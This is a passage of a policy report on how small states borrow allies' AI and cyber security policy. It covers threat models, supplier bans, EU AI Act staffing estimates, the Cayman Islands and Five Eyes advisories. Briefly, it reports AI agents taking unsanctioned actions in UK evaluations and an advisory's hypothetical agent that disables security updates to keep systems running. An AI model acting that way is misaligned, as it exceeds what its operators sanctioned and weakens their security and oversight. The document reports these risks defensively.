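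A country's own threat model can supply information that general security advisories lack. Albania hosts the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, which gave Iran a reason to punish it. The advisories listed important flaws for Albanian officials to patch, but a list of Albania's own enemies would have led them to expect an attacker who wanted to destroy data rather than collect a ransom, which makes offline backups more valuable. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over the first attack in September 2022, and a second attack followed within days.

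Vanuatu, with about 320,000 people, lost its government network in early November 2022. Officials worked with pen and paper and private email accounts, many for a month or more, while Australia helped with the repairs. The press suspected ransomware, but the government disclosed little about the attacker or how they got in. The first and last steps of the method still apply. Vanuatu's ministries depended on one network, and its loss stopped much of the government's work. It is impossible to judge whether allied guidance covered the weakness without knowing what it was.

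Three successful attacks can't show how many others good practice prevented. But in the two where the attackers' route is known, the gap was not in the written guidance and had nothing to do with AI. A small state worried about AI-assisted hackers may get more protection from applying old advice to its few essential systems than from importing new advice.

### Bans on suppliers and apps

Bans on foreign technology are harder for a borrower to check against its own threats, because the ally's evidence is often unpublished even though its conclusion is public. The file should record who assessed the risk and what the borrower's own agency published.

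In November 2018, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, stopped the telecoms company Spark from using equipment from China's Huawei in its 5G mobile network, citing a significant security risk. Australia had in effect barred Huawei three months earlier. Ministers insisted that the decision was New Zealand's own, but the agency published a short statement and no technical assessment, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of its assessment came from Australian or American intelligence. The allies did not all agree at the time. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks, then reversed the decision in July after American sanctions changed the company's chip supply.

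Lithuania, with under three million people, did its own testing. In September 2021 its cyber security centre published a study of Chinese 5G phones, which reported that software on a Xiaomi model could detect and censor 449 terms, among them "Free Tibet". Xiaomi had switched the function off for Europe, but the centre believed the company could turn it on remotely. Germany's much larger agency ran tests and reported in January 2022 that it had found nothing that called for action. Lithuania may have read too much into its results, but publishing them let another country check them, which few borrowed bans allow.

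Governments that banned TikTok from official devices mostly did so within a few weeks of one another in early 2023. New Zealand's Parliamentary Service said that it had relied on its own experts' analysis and on discussions with colleagues at home and abroad. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) adapted the American model to its own threats by advising against both TikTok and Telegram, a messaging app with Russian origins, on official devices connected to internal systems. Norway borders Russia, and its intelligence services named Russia and China as the main risks.

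Australia's February 2025 order against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek covered its products, applications and web services on government systems. The order called the security risk unacceptable but did not set out the analysis. Czechia, included here for comparison because it has slightly more than ten million people, published its reasons with its warning in July 2025, citing weak data protection and the powers of the Chinese state.

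A country copying either measure should first decide which risk it wants to address. The DeepSeek app sends a civil servant's questions to servers in China. DeepSeek also releases models that anyone can download and run on a local computer without sending data anywhere, and the risk from those would be in how the model behaves. A ban on the app does not address that second risk, and a ban based only on the DeepSeek name might stop a university from studying the models. If the evidence is secret, the agency can at least publish a sentence stating the threat the ban is meant to stop, the date, and whether its own staff did any testing.

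### Who hears first

A small state can know its own assets, and the consequences of harm to them, better than any ally does, but it depends on developers and allies to learn of new routes to harm. In its April 2026 advice, NCSC NZ relied on Anthropic's own report to describe what the company's Mythos Preview model could do, including finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks. Britain can run its own tests, and its AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, a finding that Schwab and colleagues cite among the accounts published in July 2026.

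The discoveries of December 2026 made it unusually easy to see the order in which governments are notified. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Anthropic's account mentions no other government, and the companies are withholding their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

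No small state appears to have said publicly that it was briefed before the American warning of 2 December. New Zealand had the best chance of early notice because it belongs to the Five Eyes. ABC Nyheter's *NSM advarer* (2026) reported that Norway's NSM published its own assessment the evening after the warning. On the information available, NSM saw no immediate threat to the algorithms in common use, but it expected to have much less time than it had previously assumed. It had earlier advised changing to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by 2030. Now it told organisations to start at once. It is unclear from the wording whether NSM knew more than it published.

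The other agencies' responses differed. Britain, which did know more, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems and insisted that it was not optional, Martin reported. CERT-SE's *Uppdatering från NCSC gällande kvantsäker kryptografi* (2026) left the recommendations in place for Sweden, a country of just over ten million people, but urged organisations to carry them out as fast as they safely could, citing the warnings from the US National Security Agency and large technology companies.

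A government that does not know which algorithm is weak can still act on Raddum's question. It can list its systems by how long their secrets must last and move those with the longest-lived secrets first. Norway probably reached its own position faster because NSM already kept a national risk rating, which it had raised to the second-highest level in October, according to Digi.no's *Nasjonal sikkerhetsmyndighet hever cyberrisiko-nivået* (2026).

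Access to the models themselves is also insecure. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes three dangers for countries that import frontier AI. Suppliers may raise prices or quietly offer weaker versions, which a country can counter by staying able to switch suppliers. They may ration computing power when it runs short, which is harder to guard against because countries can't stockpile AI capability. At worst, suppliers or their government may cut a country off. Leicht recommends national agreements with developers, backed by several sources of supply and some secure domestic capacity for sensitive uses.

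He writes about middle powers, and most small states would probably have to negotiate jointly. Their agreement could also require developers to notify them promptly of security findings, which would be a small burden for a developer and would have been useful in December.

### Where a country without a developer should act

If the developers are abroad, a small state can regulate the people who use their models or try to put duties on the developers. Leicht favours regulating use. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered because of repeated delays and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In his view, European technology rules once spread abroad partly because few people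 in politics paid attention, but now more do. He concludes that governing how organisations deploy AI is the workable task.

The main reply is that some dangers are determined before deployment. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which affect every product built on it. A regulator looking at one hospital's chatbot won't see what the underlying model could do elsewhere. They conclude that duties on deployers cannot straightforwardly replace duties on developers.

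A survey of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, found that sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. The bans cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

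Leicht could take these figures as support, since governments have mostly regulated where they have power, while his critics could take them as a description of the gap. The figures can't show which side is right about what would work. The places surveyed were also chosen for their large markets, regional influence or notable rule-making, so the survey probably overstates the leverage of a typical small state.

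Analysts disagree about whether EU rules will change the models that everyone else uses. One thinks that firms can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Another argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures inside the model, which would be expensive to vary by country, so signatories will apply them worldwide. In that case, small states outside the EU will get some of the protection without passing a law; otherwise, they will have to ask for it.

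A country of two million has little leverage over a developer on its own, because the company would lose almost no revenue by leaving that market. Leicht's conclusion therefore seems right for most of a small state's own lawmaking, but not for its diplomacy or purchasing. The threat sentences help the government choose a measure for each threat. If the harm would pass through a domestic bank, hospital or ministry, a domestic legal duty can interrupt it. For example, a rule that staff must call back before paying can stop a fraud that uses a deepfaked instruction. If only the developer could prevent the harm, the government can back EU or joint demands, and it can make its own contracts conditional on receiving the safety documents that the supplier already prepares for European customers.

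## Checking that the country can run the policy

A legal duty on a bank or hospital protects people only if someone has the job of enforcing it. Foreign texts often leave this job out because the government that wrote them already had an office for it. Dolowitz and Marsh would call a law borrowed without its enforcement office an incomplete transfer. An official can check for this problem before adoption by listing the jobs the text requires, naming who would do each one, and estimating how many days a year the work would take.

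### Turning a text into jobs

The official marks every sentence that tells a public body to do something, and every duty on companies that would have little effect if nobody checked compliance. For example, if suppliers must report serious incidents, the country needs someone to receive the reports, someone who understands them and someone who can order a fix. The official lists each job on its own line, with what triggers it, how often that is likely to happen, the law that gives the holder power to act, and the specific post that will do it, not just the ministry.

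The next step is to test the list on an imagined case. Suppose again that a bank uses imported software to score loan applications, and that it refuses a woman who thinks her score was wrong. Who receives her complaint? Who can demand the software's documentation from the bank, and from a supplier abroad? Who could run the software on a few hundred sample applications to see whether it treats similar people differently? Who can order the bank to stop using it, and where can the bank appeal? In a small administration the process will often stop at the testing, because a consumer office can answer a complaint but may employ nobody who can examine a model.

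Legal power and technical skill also need to be in the same office, or at least in offices that communicate. The law firm CMS notes in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system under certain conditions. CMS doubts that most of the authorities it counts, which include Greece's recycling agency and a workplace-safety office in northern Finland, could interpret the code.

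### The AI Act as a list of jobs

The Future of Life Institute's guide for governments, *The AI Act*, counts 88 responsibilities that the law gives to the national level, 18 of them for setting up the governance system. The July 2026 amendments changed some of these, so a country should base its list on a current text, such as the marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the work falls into six jobs.

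| Job | Who holds it | What it involves | Likely difficulty in a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the assessors | Notifying authority | Chooses and monitors the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale | No domestic body may ever apply, but the authority still has to exist |
| Check systems on the market | Market surveillance authority | Demands documents and data, orders corrections, imposes penalties | Needs technical staff |
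| Receive complaints and reports | Market surveillance authority | Accepts complaints from any person or company, and reports from suppliers and users | Nobody can predict the volume |
| Liaise with other countries | Single point of contact, which is one of the market surveillance authorities | Answers the Commission, other member states and the public | The work hardly shrinks with population |
| Supervise trials | The national sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems under a regulator's eye | Selects firms, agrees a plan, watches the trial | Few firms may apply |
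| Hear appeals | Usually the national courts | Reviews fines and orders | A judge may have no independent expert to call |

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the notifying authority designates the bodies that assess AI systems and does not assess the systems itself. These bodies must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. The Act also requires different people to examine a body's application and decide on it, so even a country that receives one application in five years needs two competent people. It can, however, give the examination to its national accreditation body.

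Market surveillance is the largest job, and it has already begun. The EU has postponed the strict duties on high-risk systems, but the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition at work and, since this month, apps that make fake nude images of people. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission is drafting a form for this, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, expects to become an automated tool. The tool would make the assessments easier to file, but each country would still need staff to read them.

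EU members don't need staff to enforce every part of the AI Act, because only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, a task for which Malta or Latvia would struggle to find staff. A country outside the EU that copies the whole Act would have no AI Office to enforce the chapter on these models, so it should probably leave that chapter out.

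### How many people it takes

The next example is an imaginary EU member state with 500,000 people. The figures for cases, days per case and working time are invented to show the method.

| Job | Cases a year (illustrative) | Days per case (illustrative) | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and questions | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Full investigations, with testing | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Planned checks of systems in use | 15 | 6 | 90 |
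| Incident reports | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Penalties and appeals | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Firms in the sandbox | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Alerts from other countries | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Guidance for firms and ministries | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Meetings and reports as contact point | 22 | 5 | 110 |
| Keeping the notifying procedure ready | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **900** |

If each person has 180 days a year for this work after leave, training and office administration (also an illustrative figure), the country needs 900 ÷ 180 = 5 posts. Investigations affect this estimate most. If each one took 60 days instead of 30, the total would rise to 1,080 days, or six posts, whereas doubling the number of complaints would add only about two-thirds of a post.

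The last four jobs in the table take 270 days in total, and would take about as long in a much bigger country. A country of five million with ten times as many cases for the other jobs would need 6,300 + 270 = 6,570 days, or 36.5 posts. That is 7.3 posts per million people, compared with 10 per million in the smaller country.

A five-person team can also be fragile. It might have two engineers, two lawyers and a coordinator. If one engineer leaves for a bank and recruiting a replacement takes six months, half of the technical work stops. Randma-Liiv observes that a small unit can collapse when one person leaves, so a realistic plan names a stand-in for each specialist, even if that person works at a university or in a neighbouring country.

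Real numbers should replace the illustrative ones as early as possible. The data protection office knows how many complaints it receives and how long they take to handle, and the product safety office knows how many foreign alerts arrive. The best figures for sandboxes will come from a country that has run one. According to Uuk, the AI Board, where the member states meet, discussed experiences with sandboxes and market surveillance in November 2026.

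### How the EU's own members did

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate both authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and many had announced nothing about their choices.

In March 2026, Marcelin found single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. In June, the Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had designated both a notifying and a market surveillance authority, twelve had partly done so and six had designated neither. These counts appear to disagree. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, as it stood in April, names the eight countries with contact points, so the two lists can be compared.

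| | Contact point on the Commission's list (April) | No contact point on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Both authorities designated (June)** | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta |
| **One or neither designated** | Latvia, Luxembourg, Spain | The other 15 members |

The counts measure different things. The Commission publishes the names of contact points, and it marked those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final national adoption. The institute checks whether each country has legally designated both authorities. The Commission's list also seems to run late. Denmark's law named a contact point and took effect on the day of the deadline, but the Danish entry was still blank the following April. "Eight of 27" is a fair count of published contact points, but it understates how many countries had chosen their regulators.

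CMS was far more positive, writing that all 27 member states had complied and that about 2,000 authorities would supervise AI. Most of those authorities seem to be existing regulators of products and sectors, from toys to banking. They will matter, but a country can have dozens of them without having decided who answers the Commission or handles complaints outside their sectors.

By June, eight of the EU's 15 members with fewer than ten million people had both authorities in place, compared with one of the 12 larger members, Italy. A short chain of command probably helps small states. Ireland assigned the work through a statutory instrument and Hungary through a government decree, while Germany's bill still had to pass both houses of parliament.

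The four smallest members show how much the results vary within that group:

- **Malta**, with under 600,000 people, made its Digital Innovation Authority the lead market surveillance authority, the contact point and a notifying authority. The data protection commissioner also supervises the market.
- **Luxembourg** introduced a bill in December 2024 that would give most of the work to its data protection commission and divide the notifying role among three bodies. It had not completed the designation by June 2026.
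- **Cyprus** gave all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications, the simplest arrangement in the EU.
- **Estonia**, widely admired for its digital public services, had appointed neither authority.

Austria, Bulgaria and Croatia are also small but had not appointed either one. A small population evidently allows quick designation but does not make it likely.

All 27 countries did list the bodies that protect fundamental rights and can ask for documents under the Act. They only had to name existing institutions, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies. Designating a market surveillance authority is harder because it usually takes a law, a budget and negotiation between ministries.

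These counts don't measure staff or work done. An authority with one part-time lawyer would still count as designated, although the Act requires members to give their authorities adequate money, people and equipment and to report on this to the Commission. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, explains the amended dates to companies, which is a small sign of real activity. For most other members, the first good evidence will be the annual reports that market surveillance authorities must send to the Commission.

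### The Cayman Islands

The Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, is outside the EU and can decide how much of the EU's model to use. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein argues that it should not build an EU-style system. The territory has 89,000 people, a small civil service and no AI regulator, but its financial firms handle transactions of global importance and its residents use the same platforms as people in London. She calls a separate AI regulator illogical at that scale. She writes that the islands are instead "looking to embed" AI governance in existing bodies, above all the financial services regulator and the Office of the Ombudsman.

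She has also built a network of advisers that includes Malta's national AI coordinator, the leaders of AI Singapore, the team at Digital Isle of Man, and a former chief technology officer of the British government. The lessons she draws from the small jurisdictions are to educate the public before regulating and to govern flexibly. She also argues that Cayman can move quickly, because every relevant decision-maker can meet in one room and test an approach within months.

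The International Association of Privacy Professionals published the article on its website as an opinion piece, and its author is an adviser rather than a regulator. According to Caymanian Times' *UCCI director obtains global AI governance certification bringing practical safeguards to Cayman*, she sits on the government's digital strategy task force. Cayman Compass' *Government launches digital taskforce* describes the task force's members as key private-sector figures from the local technology industry. She presents a direction that the task force favours, so the next step is to check what the government has adopted.

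The best record of the Cayman Islands' plans for AI law is *Parliamentary Question No. 83* (2026), which contains a reply that the premier, André Ebanks, gave in parliament on 6 March 2026. The islands had no AI law at the time. Ebanks aimed to have a draft legislative framework ready for consideration by the second quarter of 2027, but declined to guarantee a date. The government would decide whether to amend existing acts, such as the one on data protection, or write a comprehensive AI act after receiving a task force's recommendations, due by the end of May. Cayman Compass reported at the time that legislation could be several years away.

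More had happened within the government, where the civil service had written its first AI policy, which was awaiting final approval in March. Under it, no department could buy, try out or deploy an AI system without a joint review of cybersecurity, legal compliance, data protection, risk and fit with existing computer systems. Data protection, freedom of information and procurement laws already applied. The policy is modest, but it assigns specific jobs, and the government can enforce it on its own staff without a vote in parliament.

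Progress after that was slow. The task force was still running public surveys in mid-May, according to the Cayman Islands Government's *NCFC's Digital Transformation Strategy Task Force launches national survey* (2026). In late September, Radio Cayman's *Tech Futures Week 2026 Brings Government, Industry and Community Together* (2026) announced October focus groups to discuss, among other things, which safeguards the islands' response to AI should include. Being able to gather the people involved in a single room had not yet produced a law, though waiting may have been sensible while the EU was changing its own dates.

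Cayman's financial regulator and ombudsman have older mandates that cover some uses of AI, but Cayman has not given either of them AI duties. According to the Legal 500's *Cayman Islands*, the Monetary Authority supervises financial firms and checks that they follow financial services law. The Authority has already published guidance on using AI against money laundering, *AI in AML*. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* notes that the Ombudsman can investigate, mediate and decide data protection complaints.

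In the loan case, a Cayman resident refused credit by a licensed bank could complain to the Ombudsman about the use of her personal data, and the Monetary Authority could question the bank about its controls. However, Deasey-Weinstein's article does not assign anyone to test the software. The Ombudsman would examine an employer's recruitment software only for misuse of personal data. On the illustrative figures above, a territory of 89,000 that enacted the AI Act's whole list would need about two posts, one and a half of them for work that does not shrink with population. The people in those posts would have to be engineers, investigators and lawyers at once.

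Deasey-Weinstein has good reason to say that the EU's own trouble should make others cautious, although her evidence is the figure of eight contact points out of 27. The June figures complicate her wider claim that the AI Act does not suit small countries, because small members were the quickest to set up its institutions. But those small members have the AI Office, shared guidance and the threat of legal action from Brussels, and Cayman would have none of these. Her network helps with advice, and the Isle of Man, with a similar population, is a close comparison. Singapore is nearly 70 times larger and runs specialised agencies, so it is a better model for content than for staffing.

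### Copying the look of an institution

A government that doesn't check whether it has the staff to run a policy can end up with an authority that exists in name but does little. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry, a term sociologists took from biology, where a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one. Governments copy the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that their own do not work. Donors, neighbours and their own parliaments approve of the resemblance, and this weakens the incentive to do the harder work of making the institutions function.

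After years of violent unrest in the Solomon Islands, a small state, an international mission gave the country a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, about 800 cases waited, magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when funds were available. In Mozambique, a much larger country, the rules and formal systems for public financial management earned an average grade of B, but their use in practice earned a C. Officials there said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

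They also describe premature load bearing, which means giving a new organisation tasks that are too complex, too soon and too often, so it fails and loses the support it needed to improve. An AI authority that has to open a sandbox, inspect hospitals, assess hiring software and answer every foreign alert in its first year could easily fail in this way.

The evidence describes the pattern better than it measures it. Pritchett and colleagues calculate that the 15 least capable states would need an average of 672 years to match Singapore, but they get this figure by extending each country's average pace since independence, which would make almost any slow starter look hopeless. Their subjects are also mostly poor or war-damaged countries, whereas Malta and Cayman run competent courts and tax offices. A rich small state probably faces a narrower risk, that its AI office will do nothing while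 the rest of its government works. Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying is fine where a technical solution works everywhere, as with vaccines.

Krause (2013), in *Of institutions and butterflies*, replies that mimicry can be the first stage of real reform. In the late nineteenth century, Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, then adapted them successfully. Sweden and Chile also used foreign models when they reformed their budgets in the 1990s. Governments rarely know exactly why an institution works abroad, so copying one that performs well is a reasonable start, as long as someone then overcomes resistance in the ministries and staffs the offices.

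Krause sees the greater danger in what he calls ventriloquism, where outside advisers plan, write and run a reform in a government too fragmented to act on its own. In a study of eight countries recovering from war, seven tried to introduce multi-year budget frameworks and only one succeeded. The distinction is useful for AI policy, which consultants and development agencies often help small states to write. A simple test is whether anyone in the ministry could change the text if the consultant left. However, Krause's favourable examples are almost all large or wealthy states that are known to have succeeded, and he admits that nobody quite knows what separates successful copiers from the rest.

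For AI law, his argument means that a statute can be worth having before the staff to enforce it exist. Officials can cite it when asking the finance ministry for money, and companies can see what to prepare for. EU countries are under outside pressure to follow through, because the Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a country that does not designate its authorities. Elsewhere the law itself has to create that pressure. A good way is to bring each duty into force only after a named post has been filled, and to require the minister to explain to parliament if the post is still empty by a fixed date. If a duty takes effect with nobody to enforce it, companies learn that they can ignore it.

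A government can check whether its authority does its job or exists in name only by looking at what it did last year. The useful measures are how many complaints it closed, how many systems its staff examined, and whether any company changed anything as a result. An authority can have good reasons for low numbers in its first year, but after three years of zeros the government should change the authority or the law.

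### Existing regulators, regional bodies and foreign assessments

Depending on the job, a government that cannot fill every post on the list can give the work to regulators it already has, share it with neighbouring countries, or accept assessments that others have made.

| Remedy | Jobs it covers well | Jobs left over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | Complaints, inspections and penalties in their own sectors | Technical testing, harms that fall between sectors | Extra duties may arrive without extra staff |
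| Shared regional body | Testing, guidance, analysis of incidents, a sandbox | Orders, penalties and appeals, unless a treaty transfers them | Slow to agree and to fund |
| Recognition of foreign assessments | Checks before a product goes on sale | Complaints, checks on actual use, orders to stop | Few outside assessments exist for many uses |

Existing regulators are the natural starting point, and most AI regulators that researchers have mapped also hold older mandates. EU law explicitly allows this, as Recital 153 of the AI Act lets members appoint any kind of public entity. Ireland chose 15 existing bodies, and its government considered the country one of the few members fully ready (Euronews, 2025). A bank supervisor, for example, knows the banks and can already inspect and penalise them. But with 15 bodies, 15 sets of staff have to learn about AI, and citizens may not know which one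 to write to. Ireland planned to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate them. A smaller state could do the same with two or three specialists who serve all its regulators and sort incoming complaints.

The strongest endorsement of *regional pooling* comes from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *Final Report* (2026), written by a task force of more than 35 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It concludes that isolated national strategies cannot govern AI effectively in the Caribbean, where countries lack the infrastructure, data and skilled staff to match their ambitions. The task force wants a regional policy framework but not a single model for every country, because member states differ in population, money and institutions. The report does not include a costed plan for carrying out its proposals. Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts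 united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Union's call for a regional framework that July, when the Caribbean had agreed on a direction but did not yet have a shared AI regulator.

The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority gives expert advice and drafts common rules for five small island states, and a national commission in each country issues licences. The same division would suit AI. A regional team could test systems and write guidance, and a national regulator with its own legal powers could issue orders.

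Sharing a team may save less staff time than advocates expect. If four countries like the illustrative one each spend 250 days a year on their sandbox, foreign alerts and guidance, they spend 1,000 days in total. A shared team would need 130 days to write the guidance and screen the alerts once, and 480 days to run trials for all four, or 610 days in total. If each country also spent 40 days a year on coordination, the total would rise to 770 days, a saving of 230, which is little more than one post. The larger gain would be having several engineers on the team, so that the work could continue if one resigned.

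EU members already pool much of this work. Besides the AI Office, a scientific panel advises national authorities that ask for help, and market surveillance authorities can propose joint investigations with the Commission. The Act also lets countries set up a sandbox together or join an existing one, which would suit Luxembourg or Malta if few local firms applied.

*Recognition* means accepting another country's assessment instead of making one. Inside the EU, a certificate from an approved body in one member state is valid in all of them, so a small member can manage without its own assessment body. A country outside the EU could accept these certificates by law without anyone's permission. It would need an agreement only if it wanted the EU to accept its own assessments in return.

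Recognising EU assessments would help with medical devices, where an outside body often has to assess the product before sale, but much less with hiring or credit scoring, where the AI Act mostly lets suppliers assess their own systems. A small state that recognised an EU assessment of loan software would usually be accepting the supplier's own declaration. An assessment made abroad also may not hold for a population with a different language or health profile, so someone in the country still has to check how the system performs in use.

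Whichever remedies a government combines, a few jobs are hard to delegate. Somebody in the country has to receive the complaint, have the legal power to stop the system, and answer to a local court for the decision. If the government cannot assign these jobs to a post, it should leave the clause that depends on them out of the law for now, and record in the official's file why it did so and what would have to change before the clause could go back in.

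## Adapting an ally's security advisory

A government can issue a security advisory without a regulator or a vote in parliament, so it can borrow one long before it has filled the posts that an AI law requires. If its allies invite it, it can *co-author* a joint advisory with them. It can also *adopt* an advisory that an ally wrote for its own officials, which takes someone who knows both countries' security rules well enough to replace the foreign rules with local ones. Finally, it can *link* to the ally's page in a short notice that one person can write in an afternoon.

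### Co-authoring: the guidance on AI agents

NCSC and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It covers AI agents, which connect a model to tools, data and memory. Australia seems to have led the work. The document carries Australian copyright and an Australian helpline number, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it "has joined" the Australian agency and the other partners in releasing it.

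The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with invented cases:

- *Privilege.* An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the entries.
- *Design and configuration.* A customer-service agent checks permissions only once, at start-up, so it goes on trusting a scheduling component after an attacker has taken it over.
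- *Behaviour.* An agent reaches its goal in a way its owners did not want. If they ask it to keep a system running as much as possible, it might switch off security updates, because updates need restarts.
- *Structure.* Agents pass work to one another, so a later agent treats an earlier one's invented answer as fact and the error spreads.
- *Accountability.* Several agents share a decision, such as approving a payment, and afterwards nobody can work out which of them caused the mistake.

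The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to start small, and never to give an agent broad access. A person should approve any action that would have serious consequences or be hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies want organisations to handle all this within their existing cyber security arrangements, which suits an administration with one security officer.

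Most of the advisory's other recommendations need far more staff than limiting agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies label each set of practices for developers, vendors or operators. They ask developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity and to attack it in tests, and operators to run several independent monitoring systems that check one another. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses any agent, including threat models and regularly tested incident plans. A small state's ministry will usually be an operator that bought its agent abroad. The limit to low-risk tasks protects it more than any other recommendation, because an agent that only drafts meeting notes needs few of the other controls.

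New Zealand is the only small state that co-wrote the advisory. The partners have not published their drafts, so its influence has to be judged from the finished text. The reading list at the end contains twenty documents from the partner agencies: eleven from the two American agencies, five from Australia, two each from Britain and Canada, and none from New Zealand. This is weak evidence about influence, since New Zealand's officials may have shaped wording that nobody can trace back to them, but it shows whose standards readers will use. New Zealand's NCSC page offers the same PDF below a short summary and adds a local email address for questions.

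A small co-author has the most influence before publication, when it can ask for changes or refuse to sign. The most useful request is probably a line that lets each country's own rules fill in the details. The agencies already come close to this in the joint text by asking organisations to align their controls for agents with "national guidance and allied agreements".

After a joint advisory is published, a partner can still add its own guidance, as Britain's cyber security centre did. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre's interim advice on agents, issued after several incidents, covers human oversight, access controls, monitoring and ways to halt an agent quickly. New Zealand could do the same with a two-page document matching the joint advice to its own security manual.

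### The call to action of June 2026

Seven weeks later, the heads of the same six agencies addressed boards and chief executives directly in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026), a three-page document dated 22 June that New Zealand published on 23 June. The agency heads expect frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates, within months rather than years, and to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

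The advisory recommends that organisations disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, patch faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a breach. It acknowledges that these actions "are not new". It also recommends that defenders use AI themselves to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour. It contains no deadline, target or request to report back, so its effect in each country depends on what the government there adds.

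New Zealand added a few commitments of its own in the release that accompanied the call. NCSC described a programme of work that includes learning from vendors who have tested the models, publishing more guidance, and building security into the government's digital purchases from the start. An official could check on these commitments a year later, unlike anything in the joint statement. The statement probably helps a small agency most by adding authority to its advice, since a hospital board that ignores one local official may listen to the security chiefs of five countries.

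### Adopting: New Zealand's version of the Australian advisory

New Zealand had its own advice on frontier AI before it borrowed Australia's. In April, NCSC NZ gave senior leaders questions to ask their security teams, such as whether the team could cope with patching more often. Australia's Policy Advisory 001-2026, issued in late May, was more directive and gave government bodies a short list of what to do first. New Zealand published its version on 4 June.

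Each country refers its agencies to its own rulebooks. Australia's are the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the Information Security Manual and the Essential Eight, which are eight basic protections such as prompt patching. New Zealand's are the Protective Security Requirements, the New Zealand Information Security Manual (NZISM), and the cyber security framework and minimum standards that NCSC wrote.

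Much of the Australian wording in the table below comes from press accounts. iTnews quotes several sentences, and Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* paraphrases the priorities and the annex. The Department of Home Affairs, which issued the advisory, also summarises it on a web page, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026). The last column gives the source for each Australian entry.

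| Subject | Australia | New Zealand | Result | Australian wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | Agencies can stay protected without "the most advanced frontier AI models" | The same sentence, for New Zealand's agencies | Kept | iTnews, quotation |
| The danger | AI turns known flaws, old systems and poor upkeep into a "vulnerability storm" | The same phrase | Kept | Department of Home Affairs, summary |
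| Rules to comply with first | PSPF, Information Security Manual, Essential Eight | Protective Security Requirements, NZISM, NCSC's framework and minimum standards | Replaced | Digital Watch, paraphrase |
| Responsibility | Confirm that executives are accountable | The same | Kept | Digital Watch, paraphrase |
| Guidance to read | From the signals directorate and Home Affairs | From NCSC | Replaced | Digital Watch, paraphrase |
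| Gaps that attackers with AI could use | Find and fix them | The same | Kept | Digital Watch, paraphrase |
| Detailed requirements | Internet-facing systems, supply chains, patching, old technology, network gateways and others | Summaries of NCSC's five security functions and ten minimum standards | Replaced | Digital Watch, paraphrase |
| Intended readers | Heads of agencies, security chiefs, procurement officers, staff | Cyber security decision-makers | Narrowed | Digital Watch, paraphrase |

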